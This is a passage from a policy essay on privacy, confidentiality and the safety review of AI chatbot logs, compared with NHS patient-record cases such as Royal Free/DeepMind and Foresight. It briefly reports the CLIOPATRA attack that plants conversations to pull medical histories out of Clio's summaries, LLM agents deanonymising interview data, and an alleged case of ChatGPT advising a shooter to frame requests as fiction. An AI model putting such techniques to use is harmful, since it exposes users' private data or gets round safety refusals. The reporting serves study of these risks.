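The ICO didn't fine the trust, although it could have fined it up to £500,000. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm that later represented patients in a claim against Google, found this surprising in *Significant data breach leads to an undertaking, not a fine* (2017), given how much sensitive data the trust had handed over. A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* offers a convincing explanation. The ICO could fine an organisation only for a failure likely to cause substantial damage or distress, and the trust's failures probably didn't meet that test. The ICO also let the trust keep using Streams, which had gone live in January.

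The ICO treated DeepMind as a processor acting on the hospital's instructions, so the findings were against the trust. A pharmacy chain that let an AI company test a safety tool on its customers' chats could be found at fault in the same way. DeepMind still accepted some of the blame. In *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned*, Suleyman and King (2017) admitted that the company had been wrong not to think of itself as accountable to patients when it built tools for nurses and doctors.

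### Whose view of confidentiality counts

The law firm Linklaters reopened the argument in its audit, which the trust published in 2018. Linklaters argued that testing Streams could count as direct care after all, and that using confidential records was acceptable if doing so wouldn't trouble the conscience of a reasonable health professional.

Caldicott objected to both claims. She pointed out that the conscience test came largely from *Source Informatics*, a case about anonymised prescriptions decided before the Human Rights Act came into force (National Data Guardian, 2018). In her view, courts had since moved towards asking what the patient could reasonably expect. She acknowledged that only a court could settle the law.

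Her approach is also better for safety work. People who want to use records to make something safer usually have a clear conscience, so nearly everything they wanted to do would pass a test that depends on their conscience. The staff who tested Streams presumably had a clear conscience, and so would an engineer who used the Leeds chat to improve a suicide detector.

#### After the app went live

Caldicott wanted to consider the testing of Streams separately from its later use. Once doctors were using the app to treat patients, the argument that the data was being used for direct care was much stronger, and the trust noted in 2017 that she had raised no issues about how the app was then operating.

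But the number of records was still a problem. In October 2017, an ICO official asked whether implied consent could cover more than a million people, according to emails that the National Data Guardian's office later released. Most of those people would never return to the hospital, so the app would never inform a decision about their care.

In 2019 Caldicott's office answered a related question about searching a whole population's records for patients at high risk. These searches had section 251 support and used the NHS number as the only identifier. A patient's GP practice could see that she was at high risk and offer her care, but the local body that planned services couldn't identify her. The office expected organisations to consider whether they could leave out people with very little chance of being selected. A company that scans everyone's chats to find a few people in danger faces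 a similar question, though it usually can't tell in advance whom to leave out.

The trust had a good safety reason to test Streams before using it, but the test wasn't part of anyone's care, because the patients whose records it used got no treatment from it. For the same reason, a company couldn't justify training a detector on the Leeds chat by saying it helped the woman who wrote it.

### Why the patients' claim failed

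Andrew Prismall, a former patient, sued Google UK and DeepMind, but not the hospital, for misuse of private information. He claimed damages for a group of about 1.6 million people, including himself.

He used a representative action, in which one person can sue for a whole group without each member joining the case. The court allows this only if they all have the "same interest" in the claim. The Supreme Court had already made such claims very difficult under data protection law in *Lloyd v Google* (2021). Panopticon's *Prismall in the Court of Appeal* (2024) explains that a claim for misuse of private information looked more promising because a court can award damages for loss of control of the information alone.

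To show that everyone had the same interest, Prismall could rely only on facts that were true of every patient. The judge then had to consider the patient with the weakest case, whom UK Human Rights Blog's *Misuse of private information* (2024) calls the "lowest common denominator" claimant. Suppose one patient went to A&E once with a sprained wrist and posted a photo of the bandage online. If that patient had no realistic prospect of winning, the claim would fail for everyone, including a patient whose record showed treatment for HIV.

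The High Court struck out the claim in 2023, and the Court of Appeal upheld that decision on 11 December 2024. According to Basra, in *Court Of Appeal Upholds Strike-Out In Privacy Claim*, the claim failed because Prismall couldn't establish that every member of the group had a reasonable expectation of privacy. If he had relied on the more sensitive records to strengthen the case, the members would no longer have had the same interest. Evans (2024), in *Representative actions for mis-use of private information*, quotes the appeal judges' view that such a claim is "always going to be very difficult to bring".

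The courts didn't decide that the trust had shared the records lawfully, and the ICO's findings still stand. A patient with a very sensitive record might have done better suing alone, but few people would risk the legal costs.

Chatbot users in the UK would probably face the same obstacle if they sued together over the misuse of their logs. Their chats vary even more than hospital records do, and some users have only asked for recipes. The ICO is therefore a more realistic check on a developer than a mass lawsuit, so it is important that the ICO acts on complaints.

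### Foresight and the COVID-19 records

Foresight is an AI model that predicts the next event in a patient's medical history, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained it on the records of about 57 million people in England. The data covered more than 10 billion events, such as diagnoses and hospital admissions, between November 2018 and December 2023, according to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*.

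The project protected patients' identities much better than the Royal Free had. The NHS removed direct identifiers such as names. The researchers worked inside NHS England's secure data environment, a computer system from which they couldn't take individual records, and the model stayed there too. Amazon and the software company Databricks supplied computing power but couldn't see the data.

The dispute was about purpose, because some of the records were GP data that the NHS had collected for research on COVID-19. In Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025), David Wrigley of the British Medical Association, the doctors' union, said that GPs' representatives had not known that anyone was using this data to train an AI model. Their joint IT committee asked NHS England to pause the work and refer itself to the ICO. NHS England paused the work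 in June 2025 while its data protection officer reviewed it.

#### NHS England's defence

NHS England replied that it had strict controls and that the researchers were working under a data sharing agreement, which a group of GP advisers had reviewed. Before any results left the secure environment, NHS staff checked that the results couldn't be used to identify a patient.

The campaign group medConfidential disputed the part about the GP advisers in a complaint to the ICO. According to medConfidential's *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), the advisers discussed a broad agreement on heart disease and COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021, but Foresight began only in 2023. If so, NHS England and the GPs could both be telling the truth, because the advisers may have reviewed the agreement without being asked about training an AI model under it.

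Health Data Research UK, a charity, had been approving individual projects under that agreement through its own board. medConfidential cites minutes showing that NHS England ended this arrangement in June 2025 and sent the pending projects to its own advisory group, which declined to support most of them. In its complaint, medConfidential is openly hostile to the charity, and its evidence does not fully support some of its accusations of bad faith. But the minutes suggest that the charity's board had been applying a lower standard than the advisory group.

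#### Was it still COVID-19 research?

NHS England could argue that Foresight was COVID-19 research, because the pandemic affected almost every kind of care and a model of patients' health in those years might show those effects. UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* described Foresight as restricted to COVID-related research. But it also presented the model as a way to predict heart attacks, hospital admissions and new diagnoses, and the researchers were already exploring how to widen its scope. A model that can predict thousands of kinds of medical event is useful for far more than COVID-19, so the advisers should have had a chance to consider the model.

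The secure environment limited who could see the records and what could leave it, but it couldn't establish that the original permission covered training the model. Removing names didn't make the records anonymous. medConfidential gives the example of a woman who has given birth three times. The dates of the births are probably unique to her, and anyone who recognised them could connect her to the rest of her medical history.

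The group accepts that researchers could have built Foresight safely and through the agreed process.

#### Where the project stands

The ICO doesn't appear to have published a finding on Foresight. In September 2025, it responded to a request for its correspondence with NHS England about the model but withheld part of the information (ICO, *IC-421499-H9Y4*, 2025).

NHS England's page on the project, last edited in July 2025, describes it as "currently paused", and there seems to have been no later announcement that work has resumed. According to medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), a "flagship project", apparently Foresight, has claimed that its model succeeded, though the project's own preprint shows no evidence of this.

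### Two lawful programmes that people rejected

A programme can also fail even when it is clearly legal. The NHS has twice tried to build a national collection of GP records for research and planning, using powers that let it require practices to supply the data.

The earlier programme, care.data, lost doctors' support in 2014 because the NHS hadn't done enough to involve the public, and the government abandoned it two years later.

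The NHS tried again in 2021 with GP Data for Planning and Research. More than a million people opted out of NHS data sharing in one month, according to The Citizens' *Trust me, I'm a doctor*. The government delayed the start until September, then postponed it indefinitely. GPs in Tower Hamlets, in east London, had started a letter refusing to hand over records until the NHS met certain conditions, and 113 practices signed it. The NHS promised not to collect the data until it met three tests, which included an opt-out and a public awareness campaign.

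One man in Tower Hamlets heard about the programme from a family WhatsApp group and opted out immediately. A mother who cares for her autistic son said that if the programme collected her data, she would keep many things from her doctor. A research programme that leads patients to withhold information can damage their direct care, because a GP can't treat a symptom without knowing about it.

Opting out also has a downside for other patients, because it leaves researchers with less data. A group of 120 researchers and other experts called GP data "crucial" for discoveries that could save lives. Some experts blamed misinformation for the public's fears, and some people probably did opt out because of false rumours. But the NHS had given them little accurate information to check the rumours against.

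### Three kinds of failure

These cases went wrong in different ways, and a remedy for one problem may do nothing for another.

The Royal Free had no valid basis for its test. Writing to all 1.6 million patients beforehand would have been fairer, but it would not have turned the test into direct care. The trust needed a different permission or a test that didn't identify anyone.

NHS England and its partners used an agreement for COVID-19 research to develop Foresight, a model with much wider uses. The most likely problem is that this stretched the agreement's purpose too far. Stronger encryption would not have helped. They needed to go back to the GP advisers in 2023, describe the model and accept that they might say no.

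In 2021 the NHS had the legal power to collect GP records, but it hadn't properly told patients about its programme to do so. It could have explained the programme months before it began, while patients still had time to ask questions or refuse.

A project can fail in more than one way. The Royal Free's patients didn't know about the test, and GPs' representatives hadn't heard about Foresight. An AI company that trained a model on flagged chats from users who had opted out of training might face all three complaints. A clearer privacy policy would address only the complaint that it hadn't told them.

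## How much can be learned without staff reading identifiable conversations?

A company that relies on legitimate interests can't have staff read chats if a less intrusive method would work as well. Such a method often exists when the aim is to count something. Researchers have studied the GP records of nearly everyone in England without seeing any individual patient's record, and Anthropic has a tool that summarises millions of chats without staff opening them. These methods are much less useful for finding one dangerous conversation or explaining how a conversation went wrong.

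### Running code on records that researchers can't see

OpenSAFELY, a software platform from the Bennett Institute at the University of Oxford, analyses GP records inside the data centres that already hold them. The Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY booklet 2024* (2024) lists 58 million patient records, 181 projects and 32 organisations.

Suppose a researcher wants to know how many patients take both of the medicines that the woman in Leeds asked about.

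1. She writes a program that selects everyone with prescriptions for both drugs within three months.
2. OpenSAFELY generates random dummy records with the same structure as the real ones, and she tests her program on those.
3. When the program runs without errors, OpenSAFELY packages it and sends it into the data centre, where it runs on the real records.
4. She views the resulting tables inside the secure system, using a tool that OpenSAFELY calls Airlock, and asks to release the ones she needs.
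5. Trained output checkers examine those tables, ask for changes if a figure might identify someone, and release the rest.

Even a count can identify a person. If a table showed that one patient in a small village takes both drugs, a neighbour might guess who it is. According to the Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025), the checkers can't open the raw records either. Most checks take less than 30 minutes, and researchers usually get an answer within a week.

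Some developers and lead researchers with NHS England contracts can open the pseudonymised tables themselves when they need to for building the tools, according to *Exploring Prior Antibiotic Exposure Characteristics for COVID-19 Hospital Admission Patients*, a study that used the platform. Patients therefore still have to trust a small group of people, though far fewer than if every research team received a copy.

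### People, projects and outputs

OpenSAFELY is an unusually strict secure data environment. The paper *OpenSAFELY* explains that in a typical one, researchers log in to a remote desktop and can work directly with the dataset, but can't take individual records away. Both kinds follow the Five Safes framework, which covers people, projects, settings, data and outputs.

Researchers must pass a course before they can view results, according to *The NHS OpenSAFELY Data Analytics Service*, a notice to patients from the GP surgery Clifton Rise Family Practice. Their projects need approval and follow national standards for ethical review. The output checkers then look for figures that could reveal information about individuals and for results that don't match the approved project. The second check is important because a secure system doesn't establish that a project is within its permitted purpose,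 as the dispute over Foresight showed.

The platform also keeps permanent logs and publishes the researchers' code, so outsiders can see exactly how the researchers analysed the records. An AI company could do the same for studies that count errors, but it would have good reason not to publish a detector's code, because people could use it to evade detection.

Chats are harder to analyse this way because they are free text. OpenSAFELY works on coded diagnoses, medicines and measurements, and *Impact of COVID-19 on recorded blood pressure screening and hypertension management* notes that its dataset included no free text. A short program can count those codes, but it would miss a drug that the woman in Leeds misspelled or called "the little white ones".

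### How Clio summarises chats

Anthropic uses a language model to work out what chats are about. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described the company's original tool, which works in stages:

1. A model reads each chat and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted, leaving out private details. Ordinary software records facts such as the number of turns.
2. Clio converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups answers with similar numbers.
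3. It discards any group with too few chats or too few accounts.
4. A model reads examples from each remaining group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
5. Another check by a model removes any group whose description still contains private information.
6. Clio arranges the groups into broader categories, which staff can browse on a map.

The Leeds chat might end up in a group called "advice on combining medicines". Staff would see the group's size but not her message. A run on 100,000 chats cost about $49.

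To test accuracy, the researchers invented 19,476 conversations whose topics they knew. Clio placed 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a privacy audit of 5,000 real conversations, no group in the final output contained private information, but an audit of that size could easily miss a leak that happens once in several hundred thousand conversations.

#### Clio for safety works differently

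Those privacy results don't apply when Clio is used for enforcement. When Anthropic used Clio to find people who were breaking its rules, it switched off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff could trace the results back to accounts. The company's help page, *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data*, says that employees get no access to raw conversations, but that statement covers Clio's use for aggregate insights.

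The enforcement version uncovered a network of accounts producing keywords for search-engine spam. Staff reading individual chats would have missed it, because no single chat broke the rules. Staff then investigated the accounts.

Clio also helped Anthropic find and correct errors in its detectors, which wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text. A company can fix errors like these without reading every flagged chat, and staff then open fewer innocent ones.

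Clio looks for patterns across many conversations, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. It also can't prove that something never happens.

### Anthropic Insights and its critics

Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights. In 2026 the company let researchers from Stanford, Oxford and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, design their own studies, each covering about 250,000 conversations. The researchers received only group descriptions and counts. Anthropic acknowledges in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) that a badly worded question can put conversations in misleading categories and that "because no one can read the underlying conversations, these errors are hard to catch."

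The researchers practised on WildChat, a public collection of chats, much as OpenSAFELY's users practise on dummy records. This worked less well because practice chats need to resemble the way people talk to the model, while dummy medical records only need the right columns. WildChat contains more casual and creative chats than Claude receives, and some questions that worked on it failed on real Claude chats.

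The tool can also exaggerate harm. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that the tool may label a correct answer "overconfidence" because the model gave it without hedging. The published accuracy figures cover only topics, and the company advises using a classifier with fixed categories, rather than the tool's groups, to measure how common a harm is. A developer who wanted to count wrong drug advice should therefore define "wrong" beforehand and include "nothing notable" among the classifier's possible answers.

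#### Can the summaries leak?

Anthropic gave the published results to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks to identify someone and couldn't. They did link one group to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially.

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested a more determined attacker, who plants their own conversations among those the tool analyses. On a local copy of Clio, the attack recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the target chats when the attacker knew only the person's age, gender and one symptom. The targets were invented, and the average number of vulnerable chats fell when the tool analysed a larger collection.

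Anthropic considers this kind of attack possible but far too difficult for what an attacker would gain, partly because it publishes a study's dates only afterwards. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, may learn about a study's design in advance. They also doubt that more filters will be enough without a mathematical limit on what the results can reveal about any one person. A system called Urania provides such a limit, but these limits usually make small groups harder to see, so they might hide the rare errors a safety team wants to find.

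The attack seems unlikely to expose thousands of users, but an abusive former partner may already know someone's age and symptoms. Anthropic could make the attack harder by sampling only chats from before the researchers proposed their study.

### An illustration: 10 million conversations a day

A company needs a detector to find individual dangerous chats, and when such chats are rare, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms.

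Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day and 1 in 100,000 is of real concern, which makes 100 a day. The detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest:

- 90 of the 100 real concerns are among the flagged conversations, and the detector misses 10.
- About 10,000 of the other 9,999,900 conversations are false alarms.
- Of the 10,090 flagged conversations, 90 are of real concern, or about 0.9%.

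If staff read every flagged conversation, they would see about 3.7 million innocent ones a year. At three minutes each, reading those would take about 500 hours a day, or 63 eight-hour shifts.

A second automated stage can examine the flagged conversations more closely before anyone opens them. The table shows three possible settings.

| Second stage | Conversations people read each day | Share that are of real concern | Real concerns missed each day |
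|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,090 | 0.9% | 10 |
| Keeps 98% of real concerns, clears 80% of false alarms | about 2,090 | 4% | 12 |
| Keeps 90%, clears 95% | 581 | 14% | 19 |
| Keeps 70%, clears 99% | 163 | 39% | 37 |

The middle setting reduces the reading to less than four shifts but misses nine more concerns a day. That would be acceptable for detecting spam, but probably not for detecting planned murders. A company scanning for planned murders could choose the setting that misses only two more concerns a day and still save staff from reading about 8,000 chats a day.

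These percentages have to come from tests on flagged conversations, because a second stage that does well on ordinary chats may clear far fewer false alarms than expected. For example, both stages may wrongly flag a short story about a shooting, especially if the company trained them on similar examples.

The result also depends on how common the danger is. If 1 in 1,000 conversations were of real concern, the same detector would flag about 19,000 a day, and nearly half of those flags would be correct. Signs of suicidal thoughts are probably much more common than plans for a massacre, so the case for having people read flagged conversations may be stronger for suicide risk.

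Finding out what the detector misses is even harder. In the original example, the 10 missed conversations are among almost 10 million others. A reviewer who read 1,000 unflagged chats at random would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding one. Reviewers reading at random would invade many people's privacy and learn almost nothing about the rarest dangers. They would learn more from invented test conversations, user reports and chats that scored just below the detector's threshold.

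### Why removing names doesn't make a chat anonymous

A company can protect people by deleting names before staff or researchers read the chats, but the remaining details can still identify someone.

In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about how they use AI, after removing identifying details. Li's *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) used ordinary language models with web search to link 6 of 24 scientists' interviews to particular published works, and in some cases to one person. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) identified 9 of the 33 scientists it tried, though the researchers had to judge the matches by hand and weren't certain of the true rate.

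Scientists are easy targets because they publish their work. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) searched for all 1,250 interviewees and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. Wen and Li also created 822 artificial interviews based on real people with public web pages, so that they could check every answer. The best models identified about 48% of these people. The researchers then masked names and similar details in a sample of interviews that models had already identified, and at least one model still identified the person in 85% of them.

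The woman in Leeds may have no public web page, so she would probably be much harder for a stranger to identify. But a colleague could recognise her from her medicines and a remark about her brother. The risk also grows if the company keeps all her chats together under a code number, because a job mentioned in March and a street mentioned in June may be enough to identify her when combined. Separating the chats would reduce that risk, but investigators could not then see a danger that developed over several weeks.

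#### EDPS v SRB

In *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice considered whether comments without names are still personal data. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had asked shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular for comments on possible compensation. It passed 1,104 of these comments to the consultancy Deloitte, with a random code in place of each name. According to the judgment, only the board could connect a code to a person. Some shareholders and creditors complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their comments.

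According to the court's press release on *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the court found that comments collected by the Single Resolution Board related to the people who wrote them, because a personal opinion is closely linked to the person who expresses it. It also found that pseudonymised data isn't necessarily personal data for everyone, because a recipient may have no realistic way to identify anyone. But it held that the board's duty to tell commenters who would receive their comments depended on whether the board itself could identify them when it collected the comments, which it could.

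The case concerned the data protection rules for EU institutions, which courts interpret the same way as the GDPR where the provisions match. An AI company that can link a chat to an account must therefore tell users who will receive their chats, even if the recipient sees only a code.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a July draft open for consultation until the end of October, apply the ruling to outside organisations. A contractor who reviews chats on the developer's instructions must treat them as personal data if the developer can identify the users. The same chats might be anonymous data for an independent university, but only if it had no realistic means of identifying anyone. The draft warns that AI agents are likely to make identification easier, and it doesn't treat a contractual ban on identifying people as equivalent to a legal ban.

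The draft has three tests for anonymous data:

- No combination of details is unique to one person.
- Nobody can match the data with information about the same person held elsewhere.
- Nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about an individual from it.

A chat that fails one of these isn't automatically personal data, but the company must investigate further. The Leeds chat would probably fail at least the first, but a count of 4,000 similar errors should pass all three. The draft also tells companies not to call data "de-identified" if people can still be identified. OpenAI and Anthropic both use that word for chats they keep for training, so they would have to show it is accurate.

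Anonymising chats is itself a use of personal data, so it needs a lawful basis and, for a chat like the woman's, an Article 9 condition. The law could change, because the EU's Digital Omnibus included a new definition of personal data. The Commission and the member states still disagreed about that definition in June, according to Noerr's *Digital Omnibus AI is nearing the finish line*.

The UK Court of Appeal took the same approach to data security in *DSG Retail Ltd v The Information Commissioner*, decided in February 2026. Hackers had stolen card numbers and expiry dates from the retailer DSG, mostly without customers' names. The court held that DSG had to protect any data it could link to a person, whether or not the hackers could do so. The case arose under the Data Protection Act 1998, but the reasoning probably applies to the current law too. If so, an AI company would also have to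 protect chats stored without names that it could link to users.

### What only the transcript shows

Suppose a summary of the Leeds chat reads, "The user asked whether she could combine two medicines, and the model wrongly said yes." Several conversations would fit that summary. The model might have been wrong from the start, or it might have warned her correctly and then changed its answer when she wrote that a pharmacist had approved the combination. Or she might have misspelled one drug's name, so that the model answered about a different drug.

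The model may lack a medical fact, agree too readily with users, or fail to ask which drug someone means. Each problem needs a different remedy, and investigators can tell them apart only by reading the exact words of the conversation in order.

The order of messages matters just as much when a user seems dangerous. If ChatGPT did advise the Tumbler Ridge shooter to present requests as fiction, as alleged, a summary that mentioned only "violent fiction" would leave that out. A reader of the transcript could see whether the user or the model suggested the fictional framing, and what the model had refused to answer before that.

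Investigators could read the woman's chat without her account details and with her brother's name replaced by "my brother", but they should keep anything that affects the medical answer, such as her age or dose. The edited chat is still personal data, but investigators learn much less about her from it.

Even a transcript can't show whether she took the tablets, and investigators may need separate records of the model's version and hidden instructions to reproduce the answer.

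Counting similar errors also requires staff to read some chats, because otherwise nobody knows whether the classifier labels them correctly. Reading a random sample of 100 chats it labelled "wrong drug advice" would show what share of those labels are right, to within about 10 percentage points. This is far less intrusive than reading every chat with that label, and the same transcripts could show investigators how the mistakes happened.

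## Where does the comparison with patient records hold, and where does it fail?

Sometimes a conversation log is a patient record. Some GPs and hospital doctors in England use an ambient scribe, an AI product that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes or a letter. If the woman in Leeds had told her GP about her medicines with a scribe running, a technology company's software would have captured much the same words as she typed into the chatbot, but the company would have had far less freedom to use them.

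### An AI scribe in the consulting room

The GP practice or hospital should be the controller under NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, which the ICO and the National Data Guardian reviewed. The controller decides what the scribe is for and tells the supplier how to handle the data, including how long to keep it. The practice would rely on its public task, the health care condition in Article 9 and the woman's implied consent.

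The GP must tell the patient about the scribe at the start of the appointment, and can't use it if she refuses. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer users a comparable choice about automated scans. A GP can offer the choice more easily because doctors can still write their own notes.

Once the GP has checked the summary, the practice can delete the recording and transcript, unless it needs them to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. Accurx, which supplies a scribe, states in a template impact assessment that its software deletes the audio as soon as it has transcribed it. Deleting the audio protects patients' privacy, but it can destroy evidence. Suppose the summary gives a dose of 50 milligrams and the GP remembers saying 15. Without the audio, nobody can tell whether the software transcribed the dose wrongly or the GP said the wrong number.

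#### What the supplier may do with transcripts

NHS England expects care organisations to ensure that suppliers use patient data only for the individual's care. A supplier that decides a significant part of the purposes and means of processing may become a joint controller, sharing legal responsibility with the care organisation.

Under Article 28(10) of the UK GDPR, a processor that ignores its instructions and reviews transcripts for its own purposes becomes a controller for that review. The ICO's *What responsibilities and liabilities do processors have in their own right?* confirms that such a processor then has the same liability as any other controller.

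The supplier would need its own lawful basis and Article 9 condition, and couldn't rely on the practice's. It would probably also breach confidentiality, because the patient's implied consent covers her care, and the National Data Guardian concluded in the Royal Free case that developing a product isn't care.

The scribe guidance doesn't cover research or the training of new AI products. For AI research that needs identifiable records, NHS England's *Artificial intelligence guidance for IG professionals* says explicit consent is likely to be impractical because of the number of people involved, so researchers would have to apply for section 251 approval. If the purpose changes, patients must be told before the new use begins.

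It can be hard to tell when fixing an error becomes training. Kafico's *Heidi Scribe Patient Information Guide* (2025) describes an AI scribe whose system logs and user feedback are checked for transcription errors, and says an incident may lead to "adjustments to AI model training as necessary". Engineers who learn that the software confuses two drug names could record actors saying those names, without using any patient's words. Adding a patient's consultation to the training data would use it mainly for other people's benefit, which NHS England's rule seems to exclude.

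In the July 2026 version of its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, NHS England also expects care organisations to collect and analyse their monitoring data on these products independently of the manufacturer. With a consumer chatbot, the developer usually holds the only complete set of logs, so outsiders can't easily check its conclusions.

NHS England also warns that some staff may use AI tools their employer hasn't approved. A GP who pastes a patient's history into a personal chatbot account copies part of the patient's record into a consumer log, and the practice can't control how long anyone keeps that copy.

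### When the customer is another business

The controller rules also apply outside the NHS. The law firm Goodwin (2026) explains that business versions of AI tools generally let the customer keep ownership of the data, exclude it from training models for others, and give the customer more control over retention and access. If the woman had used a chatbot that a pharmacy chain ran on these terms, the chain would normally be the controller.

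The developer can still do some safety work as the chain's processor. Processors have to keep data secure, so the developer can block an attack on the chain's chatbot in that role. But if it searched the chain's chats to study how the model behaves, without the chain asking for the study, it would be pursuing its own purpose rather than acting as a processor. Someone would then have to tell the woman, who thought she was writing to a pharmacy, that the developer was using her chat this way.

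Anthropic's 30-day retention of business customers' prompts to its most capable models is harder to classify. Anthropic decided to keep the prompts and for what purpose, which suggests that it is a controller for that retention. It could reply that it is protecting the service its customers bought. That argument is good when Anthropic is looking for attacks on those customers, but weaker when it searches the prompts for people planning harm elsewhere.

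The contract may not settle whether a developer is a controller. An article published by the Association of British Investigators argues from case law that a court may treat a tool's provider as one if the tool profoundly affects people's fundamental rights. This is a prediction, but a developer that bans people or reports them to the police would be an obvious candidate for such treatment.

#### Contracts under which the developer keeps no logs

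A business customer may want the developer to keep no logs. Software can still check each message as it passes, as the European Commission's scanner does. But if the model gives dangerous advice, the developer has nothing to examine afterwards. The pharmacy chain may have the only copy of the conversation and would have to investigate, much as a hospital examines its own notes.

The developer also couldn't count how often the same error occurred across its customers. It could ask them to report incidents without names, as hospitals do to the NHS's national database. A useful report would give the two drugs, the model's version and the wrong answer. These reports would miss errors that customers didn't notice, and a chain that feared a lawsuit might not report at all.

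These arrangements leave different organisations in charge of the log:

| | AI scribe in a GP practice | Pharmacy chain's chatbot | Consumer chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what the log is for | The practice | The chain | The developer |
| What the developer may do with it | Follow the practice's instructions, for the patient's care | Follow the chain's instructions; it becomes a controller if it sets its own purposes | Whatever its stated purposes and data protection law allow |
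| Who can investigate a wrong answer | The practice, with the supplier's help | The chain, and the developer if it has logs and permission | Mainly the developer |

### What consumer chats have in common with patient records

People tell chatbots things they would otherwise tell a doctor, and a chat log can reveal more than a patient record. A GP summarises what the patient said, and NHS England reminds clinicians to consider whether information about other people belongs in the notes. Nobody edits a chat log this way, so it keeps details a GP might leave out, such as the name of the user's brother.

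Doctors and chatbots also depend on people being frank. If the woman left out one of her medicines because she was afraid of who might read the message, neither a GP nor a chatbot could warn her about the combination.

Much of the benefit of later use goes to other people. Researchers who count cases of wrong drug advice may protect the next person who asks, but the woman has already had her answer. Patients whose records the NHS uses for research are in a similar position. They accept a risk to their privacy for a study that brings them little benefit, as she does, so the people running such studies should keep that risk small.

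These similarities are good reasons to protect chat logs as carefully as medical records, but they don't show that a developer has the same authority to use chat logs that the NHS has to use patient records.

### Does a developer owe its users confidentiality?

A GP clearly owes patients a duty of confidentiality, but it is unsettled in English law whether a chatbot company owes one to its users. Some recent official statements suggest it doesn't.

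The judiciary's October 2025 guidance on AI, quoted in Carter Camerons' *The court gave privilege and the court has taken privilege away*, advises judges to treat anything typed into a public chatbot as "published to all the world". The Upper Tribunal went further the following month in *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, often called *Munir*, which concerned lawyers who had cited non-existent cases generated by AI. The tribunal added that uploading confidential documents to a tool such as ChatGPT places them "on the internet in the public domain" and breaches client confidentiality.

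This is wrong as a description of an ordinary chat, because a stranger can't search the web and find what the woman in Leeds typed into her account. If her message were public, a company could argue that she had "manifestly made public" her health data, one of the ten Article 9 conditions, but hardly anyone would accept that argument.

The tribunal was also considering what lawyers owe their clients, not what a developer owes its users. The law firm Osborne Clarke explains that the High Court isn't bound by the tribunal's view and could find that information stays confidential after someone enters it into an AI tool. The barrister Fields argues in *When You Upload, What Have You Disclosed?* that how these tools actually handle documents should change how lawyers read *Munir*.

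The Chancellor of the High Court, one of England's most senior judges, was more cautious than the tribunal. In his speech *Legal professional privilege in the Age of AI* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2026), he concluded that public AI systems "do not appear to be confidential", but accepted that there may be more to say about what happens to the information.

#### Applying the ordinary test

The woman's message is plainly private, so it passes the first part of the confidentiality test. The test also requires that the company knew or should have known that she wrote it in confidence, which OpenAI would find hard to deny. Its chief executive wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (Altman, 2025) that a person's AI account may be among the most personally sensitive they will ever have, and compared conversations with AI to those people have with doctors and lawyers.

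The company would reply that it told her about monitoring and disclosure in its privacy policy. An American court accepted a similar argument in a case about Claude. According to the National Law Review, the court held that users can't reasonably expect confidentiality because the privacy policy expressly permits the company to collect and disclose what they write. American courts don't all agree, though. New Law Journal's *AI privilege battles expose risks* (2026) describes another case in which AI-generated material kept its legal protection because the user hadn't disclosed it to an opponent.

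If English courts adopted the argument about privacy policies, the company most open about its practices would owe its users the least confidentiality. GP practices also publish privacy notices that list several uses of patients' records, and they still owe patients confidentiality. Courts could more sensibly treat the notice as defining what the company may do, and any other use as a possible breach.

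Under that approach, the company could scan the woman's chat and have a trained reviewer read it if it had clearly told her about both. It couldn't sell the chat to an insurer, and an employee couldn't repeat it to friends. A claim for misuse of private information, which depends on what privacy she could reasonably expect, would probably produce similar results. A duty of confidentiality would therefore still allow most safety review, but it would make it riskier for the company to rely on vague purposes such as "AI safety research".

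### Would an "AI privilege" help?

Altman has proposed a legal privilege for chats, like those that protect people's conversations with doctors, lawyers and therapists. A privilege can keep a secret out of court even when it is relevant evidence, whereas confidentiality limits what the recipient may do with it. Quartz's *Sam Altman knows people don't want to chat a snitch* reports that he wants to avoid having to hand over users' compromising data to courts.

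Courts can currently order the disclosure of relevant chats even if the user isn't a party to the lawsuit. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Privilege* gives the example of the New York Times's case against OpenAI.

The Chancellor illustrated the case for extending legal privilege to AI conversations by asking ChatGPT whether he could sue a builder who had broken his window. It explained the law and offered a more precise view if he gave more details, much as a solicitor might. Privilege would protect the same conversation with a solicitor. But in 2013 the UK Supreme Court refused to extend it even to accountants who give tax advice, and anyone arguing for an AI privilege would have to address that decision. The Chancellor took no side on whether the law should change.

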